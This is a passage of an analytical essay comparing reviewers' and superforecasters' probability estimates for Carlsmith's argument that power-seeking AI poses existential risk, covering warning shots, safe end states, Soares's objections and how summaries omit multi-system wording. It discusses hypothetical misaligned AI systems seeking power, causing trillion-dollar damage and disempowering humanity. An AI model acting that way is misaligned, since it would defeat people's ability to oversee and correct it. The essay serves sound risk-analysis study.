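Eight of the twelve reviewers gave premise five a higher probability than Carlsmith did, yet seven put the overall risk below his 5%. Wallace is the clearest case. He thinks disempowerment is likely once misaligned systems are in demand, but he gives only a 10% chance that anyone can build APS systems by 2070. His 95% for premise four applies only to the 24 of 1,000 imagined futures in which the first three premises hold, while Carlsmith's 65% applies to 208.

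Judging by their numbers, the engineer and Aschenbrenner both seem to trust people to correct misaligned systems, the engineer before the trillion dollars of damage and Aschenbrenner after it. Their reasons mostly support this reading. Aschenbrenner explained his 65% for premise four by saying that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. The engineer's optimism about warning shots explains the 10% for premise four but not the 90% for premise five. The engineer may have thought that if early warnings and reforms had failed so badly, there was little reason to expect later ones to work.

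Aschenbrenner's 20% depends partly on which outcomes he counted, apart from how likely he thought correction was. He wrote that he was mostly counting only catastrophic disempowerment, which left out cases in which people relax and let a slightly misaligned system take over, such as one that maximises GDP and neglects opera. Carlsmith's premise five covers any permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, so the two numbers measure somewhat different things. Carlsmith replied that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, he expects that people wanted to stop what was happening but couldn't.

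If the first three premises held, news of a trillion-dollar failure would raise the engineer's estimate of disempowerment from 9% to 90%, but Aschenbrenner's only from 13% to 20%. A government that shared the engineer's view should spend nearly everything on preventing the first big failure, while one that shared Aschenbrenner's should reserve a good deal for the aftermath.

Nanda thought warning shots should be a separate variable, to show where a reader's optimism lies. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance that people respond adequately to early warnings, and an 87% chance of trillion-dollar damage if they don't. Multiplying the 75% chance of an inadequate response by 87% gives Carlsmith's 65%. A reader who trusts governments more could raise the 25% and leave the rest alone. The separate variable would also make it clear that premise five applies only where this response has failed.

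The computer scientist thought Carlsmith had neglected the connection between misuse and misalignment, since people might also learn from disasters that other people cause with AI. For example, if a gang used an obedient system to shut down a country's hospitals, the damage would not count towards premise four, but the laws that followed might stop a misaligned system ten years later.

### Lifland on safe end states

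Lifland's main complaint was that Carlsmith's premises, which describe the steps to a catastrophe, lead readers to consider whether a particular system or set of systems will disempower humanity. He would rather they considered how the world could reach a state in which no actor deploys such a system. He compared this with strategy board games, where players often aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly sure of winning.

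For AI, the final win condition would be a universe full of value in which aligned systems keep the chance of a dangerous newcomer near zero. Lifland also suggested an intermediate win condition, in which the major developers would agree to slow down and use aligned systems short of APS to police anyone who didn't. Meanwhile, researchers would work on alignment with the help of those systems or of whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains.

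He expected Carlsmith's approach to produce two errors. Readers struggle to account intuitively for the number of relevant actors, and they are reluctant to give very high probabilities because doing so feels overconfident. But such probabilities may be correct if a safe state is hard to reach.

An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose that from 2050 onwards there is a 3% chance each year that some actor deploys a system nobody can stop. Each developer may look fairly safe on its own, but the chance of at least one disaster is 46% by 2070 and 88% by 2120, and it keeps rising towards certainty unless something ends the danger. If there is also a 3% chance each year that the world reaches a safe state, the long-run risk is 50%. If that chance is only 1% a year, the risk is 75%. The long-run risk depends as much on how soon the world becomes safe as on how dangerous each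 year is, and none of the six premises addresses how soon the world becomes safe.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future was too broad a task because it would bring in misuse of aligned systems, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which no actor deploys a disempowering system, and that the report could make the need for such a state clearer. Lifland answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

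This objection applies less to Carlsmith's 65% for premise four than Lifland's wording suggests, because Carlsmith's reasons for that figure already include the variety of actors and the pressure between them. His reasons for the 40% in premise five include nothing similar. A reader could therefore imagine a single recovery from a single crisis, but correction would have to keep working against every later developer as well.

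Lifland's credences in the six premises multiply to 30%. He put the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe, including those the premises don't cover, at about 35% to 40%.

### Soares on what survival needs

Soares put the risk far higher, at 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps in Carlsmith's three-premise version. He disagreed with Carlsmith about the arithmetic as well as about the world.

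Like the forum commenters, Soares worried about middling probabilities. He argued that if a forecaster gives each step about 50%, a claim with n steps ends up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate came mainly from the number of steps.

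He recommended more extreme probabilities for the later steps, because if the first two or three things on a list have happened as predicted, whoever wrote the list probably understood something, and the rest become much more likely. He admitted that he hadn't fully managed this. His quick answers to the six-premise version (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%) multiply to 69%, lower than his three-premise figure. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry, gave an overall risk of 65%, although his six credences multiply to about 44%. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a slightly lower figure than his six-premise one, so splitting a claim further doesn't always lower the result.

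The appendix to Carlsmith's report restates the argument positively, as reasons why the catastrophe won't happen, which seems at first to answer Soares. It replaces each of the six premises with its opposite. The catastrophe is avoided if any one of these opposites is true, and the probability of that comes to about 95%.

Soares pointed out that the positive version does not answer his objection. If someone puts every step near 50%, the negative version gives a risk near 1 in 64 and the positive version gives a chance of survival near 63 in 64, which is the same answer. The positive version can change the result only if a reader gives different credences when the wording is reversed. Carlsmith confirmed that this was its main purpose, because people may think it virtuous to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to whatever claims they are shown.

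Soares wanted an argument in which survival depends on several things all going right. In his example, survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that is competent about alignment. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chance of survival at 22.5%. He said these weren't his own numbers.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but thought the estimate depended on whether people need all three conditions to survive. They might survive with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Assuming people always survive when all three conditions hold, Soares's 22.5% chance of survival is correct only if missing any one of them is always fatal. If people survive half the time when at least one is missing, the chance is 61%, and if they survive nine times in ten, it is 92%.

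Neither of them counted the actors inside each condition. The 60% for a competent research culture could describe one community with a 60% chance of being competent, or ten laboratories that are each 95% reliable, if all of them have to be competent and their failures are independent. The negations of Carlsmith's premises can also depend on many actors. Survival needs only one of the six premises to be false, but premise four is false only if everyone's systems together do less than a trillion dollars of damage. If any single failure would exceed that, every developer and deployer has to avoid such a failure.

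If ten independent actors each have a 10% chance of a high-impact failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. A reader who pictured one typical actor would instead give premise four 10%, and the total risk would fall from about 5% to 0.8%. Rewording the premise as "high-impact failures won't occur" would probably make this misreading worse, since 90% is a natural answer for one careful company.

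### Carlsmith's replies to Soares

Carlsmith thought that an argument has a certain number of real parts and that the skill is in finding them, so he rejected the idea that fewer steps are always better. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires three unlikely events, so it is right to split it up. He thought the argument about AI has at least two separate parts, that AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and that three is close to the minimum.

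He agreed that some hidden factor might make several premises true together, and that a good argument would state that factor as a separate premise. His candidates were fast or concentrated growth in capabilities, general incompetence, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist at Soares's institute, is generally right. He saw no strong link between how hard alignment is and how well the world responds.

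He also offered an alternative two-step argument, in which advanced AI arrives by 2070 and Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about how likely doom then is. This argument can be used to test the 5% estimate. Carlsmith gives the first step a 65% chance. If the pessimists being right means a 95% chance of catastrophe, a reader who gives them a 15% chance of being right gets a 9% risk from this route alone. To stay at 5% or below, the reader can give them no more than about an 8% chance.

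They also disagreed about how much time there would be. Soares expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between the first team having a sufficiently capable system and someone else deploying one. The number of actors directly affects how long that period lasts. For example, if the first team needs a year to make its system safe, and each rival has an independent 5% chance every month of deploying an unsafe one, the team has about a 54% chance of getting that year with one rival and about a 5% chance with five.

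Soares imagined a case where a government has a copy of a dangerous system and is using it recklessly, and the team that built the system deploys it too because it thinks its own deployment is less risky. Carlsmith found this "pretty imaginable". But he expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and he expected regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology to delay large-scale use. He warned against picturing a single big red button that somebody presses without any idea of what will follow.

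Soares wrote that "Team Earth" needs a "pivotal action", in which one actor uses an AI system to prevent every other system from destroying the world and hands control to a process that can make the future go well. This is a strong form of the one-is-enough rule, because a single success would end the danger. The other actors would lose their independence, since they would have to accept what that actor had done. Lifland's coordinated slowdown needs many more participants but doesn't require any of them to control the rest.

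On premise four, Soares argued that trillion-dollar warning shots would be rare. He thought a system able to do that much damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, and that capabilities might cross that gap in a weekend. He assumes that one system at one level of ability does all the damage. Carlsmith's wording also covers damage done by hundreds of weaker systems together, in which case the narrow gap would not matter.

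Carlsmith was nonetheless sympathetic, and replied that he had been thinking of revising premise five to reflect a closer connection between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. If that had been the only change behind his later total of more than 10%, premise five would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%.

Soares doubted that a warning would help even if one came. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, but predicted that governments would fail to ban gain-of-function research even though only "a mere handful of academics" were defending it, whereas AI would have large businesses behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before an extreme effort,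 such as turning off the whole internet, stopped it. He could picture worldwide research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a case might be enough, but thought the scenario was too specific to be likely.

Carlsmith attributed the whole disagreement to his giving more weight than Soares to the possibility of good news on many separate questions. Alignment might be easy, progress might be slow, governments might be competent, and even overcautious governments might help by accident. He thought each possibility created a substantial chance that one of the premises was false, and that these chances added up.

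### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later ran a larger review with 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. The forecasters answered nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers, plus a question about whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave them a different result from estimating the risk directly.

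The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The results are the medians of everyone's final forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
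| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians for those premises gives about a 42% chance that misaligned systems are tempting and aligned ones much harder to build, twice his 21%. Their estimates also imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, not far from his 13.5%, but only about a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, compared with his 5.4%. So most of the disagreement is about what happens after the damage, which puts the superforecasters closer to Aschenbrenner than to the engineer.

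The superforecasters' 5% is easier to understand if a single actor can stop a takeover. Suppose again that five independent governments respond to the crisis. If one success is enough, each government needs to be only 45% reliable for people to keep their power 95% of the time. If all five must succeed, each has to be 99% reliable. The superforecasters may have had another reason for their estimate, such as expecting systems to be too weak to take over at all. But anyone who accepts the 5% and believes that one reckless country can undo everyone else's work must also believe that all the other countries are remarkably reliable.

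Multiplying the six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% the group gave for the whole argument. Part of this gap may arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives them 5% and 80%, another 80% and 5%, and the last 5% and 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, and these multiply to 0.25%. But the forecasters' own totals are 4%, 4% and 0.25%, with a median of 4%. The gap therefore doesn't prove that splitting the argument misled anybody.

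The forecasters also answered broader questions. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The 6% is hard to compare with the 1% estimate because it uses a different definition and a longer period, which includes catastrophes after 2070. Definitions also affected the main survey, where one AI expert gave separate forecasts for two meanings of "strategic awareness" and Carlsmith averaged them in the public table.

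Carlsmith changed his mind only a little. The written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far ahead, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that some thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He also regarded premise six as largely a matter of ethics, which gave him another reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, reasoning that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less so.

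### What the shorter versions leave out

Most people who discuss the argument encounter it in a version shorter than the questionnaire, and these versions often cut the wording about many systems first.

| Version | Trillion-dollar damage | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' questionnaire | "Some" systems, "collectively" | "Some" power-seeking, "in aggregate" |
| Carlsmith's three-premise version | Left out | "Systems" disempower humans at a catastrophic scale |
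| Column headings in Carlsmith's table of reviews | "High-Impact Failures" | "Disempowerment" |
| Carlsmith's note on multiplying the superforecasters' medians | "Systems" cause at least a trillion dollars of damage | "Systems" cause full human disempowerment |
| Thorstad's one-sentence summary | Left out | Agents seek power, "thereby disempowering humanity" |

Carlsmith's own short versions keep the plural, so a careful reader can still tell that more than one system may be responsible. But they leave out the reminder that the total is what counts.

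The last row comes from Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which attributes the argument to Carlsmith among others. In this summary, artificial agents "with a wide variety of goals" will be motivated to seek power, which disempowers humanity and causes the catastrophe. The wording suits the paper, which examines mathematical results about instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. These include a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. But as a summary of Carlsmith, it omits any step at which people could decide not to deploy a system, or notice it and stop it.

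Omitting "some" also changes which objections work. If Thorstad showed that only 5% of possible goals lead a system to seek power, that would greatly weaken the claim that agents in general seek it. It would barely affect premise four's requirement that some systems do, because among 200 systems with independently chosen goals, at least one would almost certainly have a goal in that 5%. Whether those systems could do a trillion dollars of damage is a separate question.

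For premise five, the same finding could be very reassuring. Carlsmith worries most about the case where basically all of the most capable systems are misaligned. If the systems' goals were independent, the chance that the ten strongest were all in the misaligned 5% would be about one in ten trillion. Carlsmith would answer, as he did to Aschenbrenner, that the failures have a common cause. Thorstad's review put the chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones at 0.1%, while Carlsmith put it at 40%. That disagreement accounts for a factor of 400 in the difference between their totals, before any disagreement about how many systems fail.
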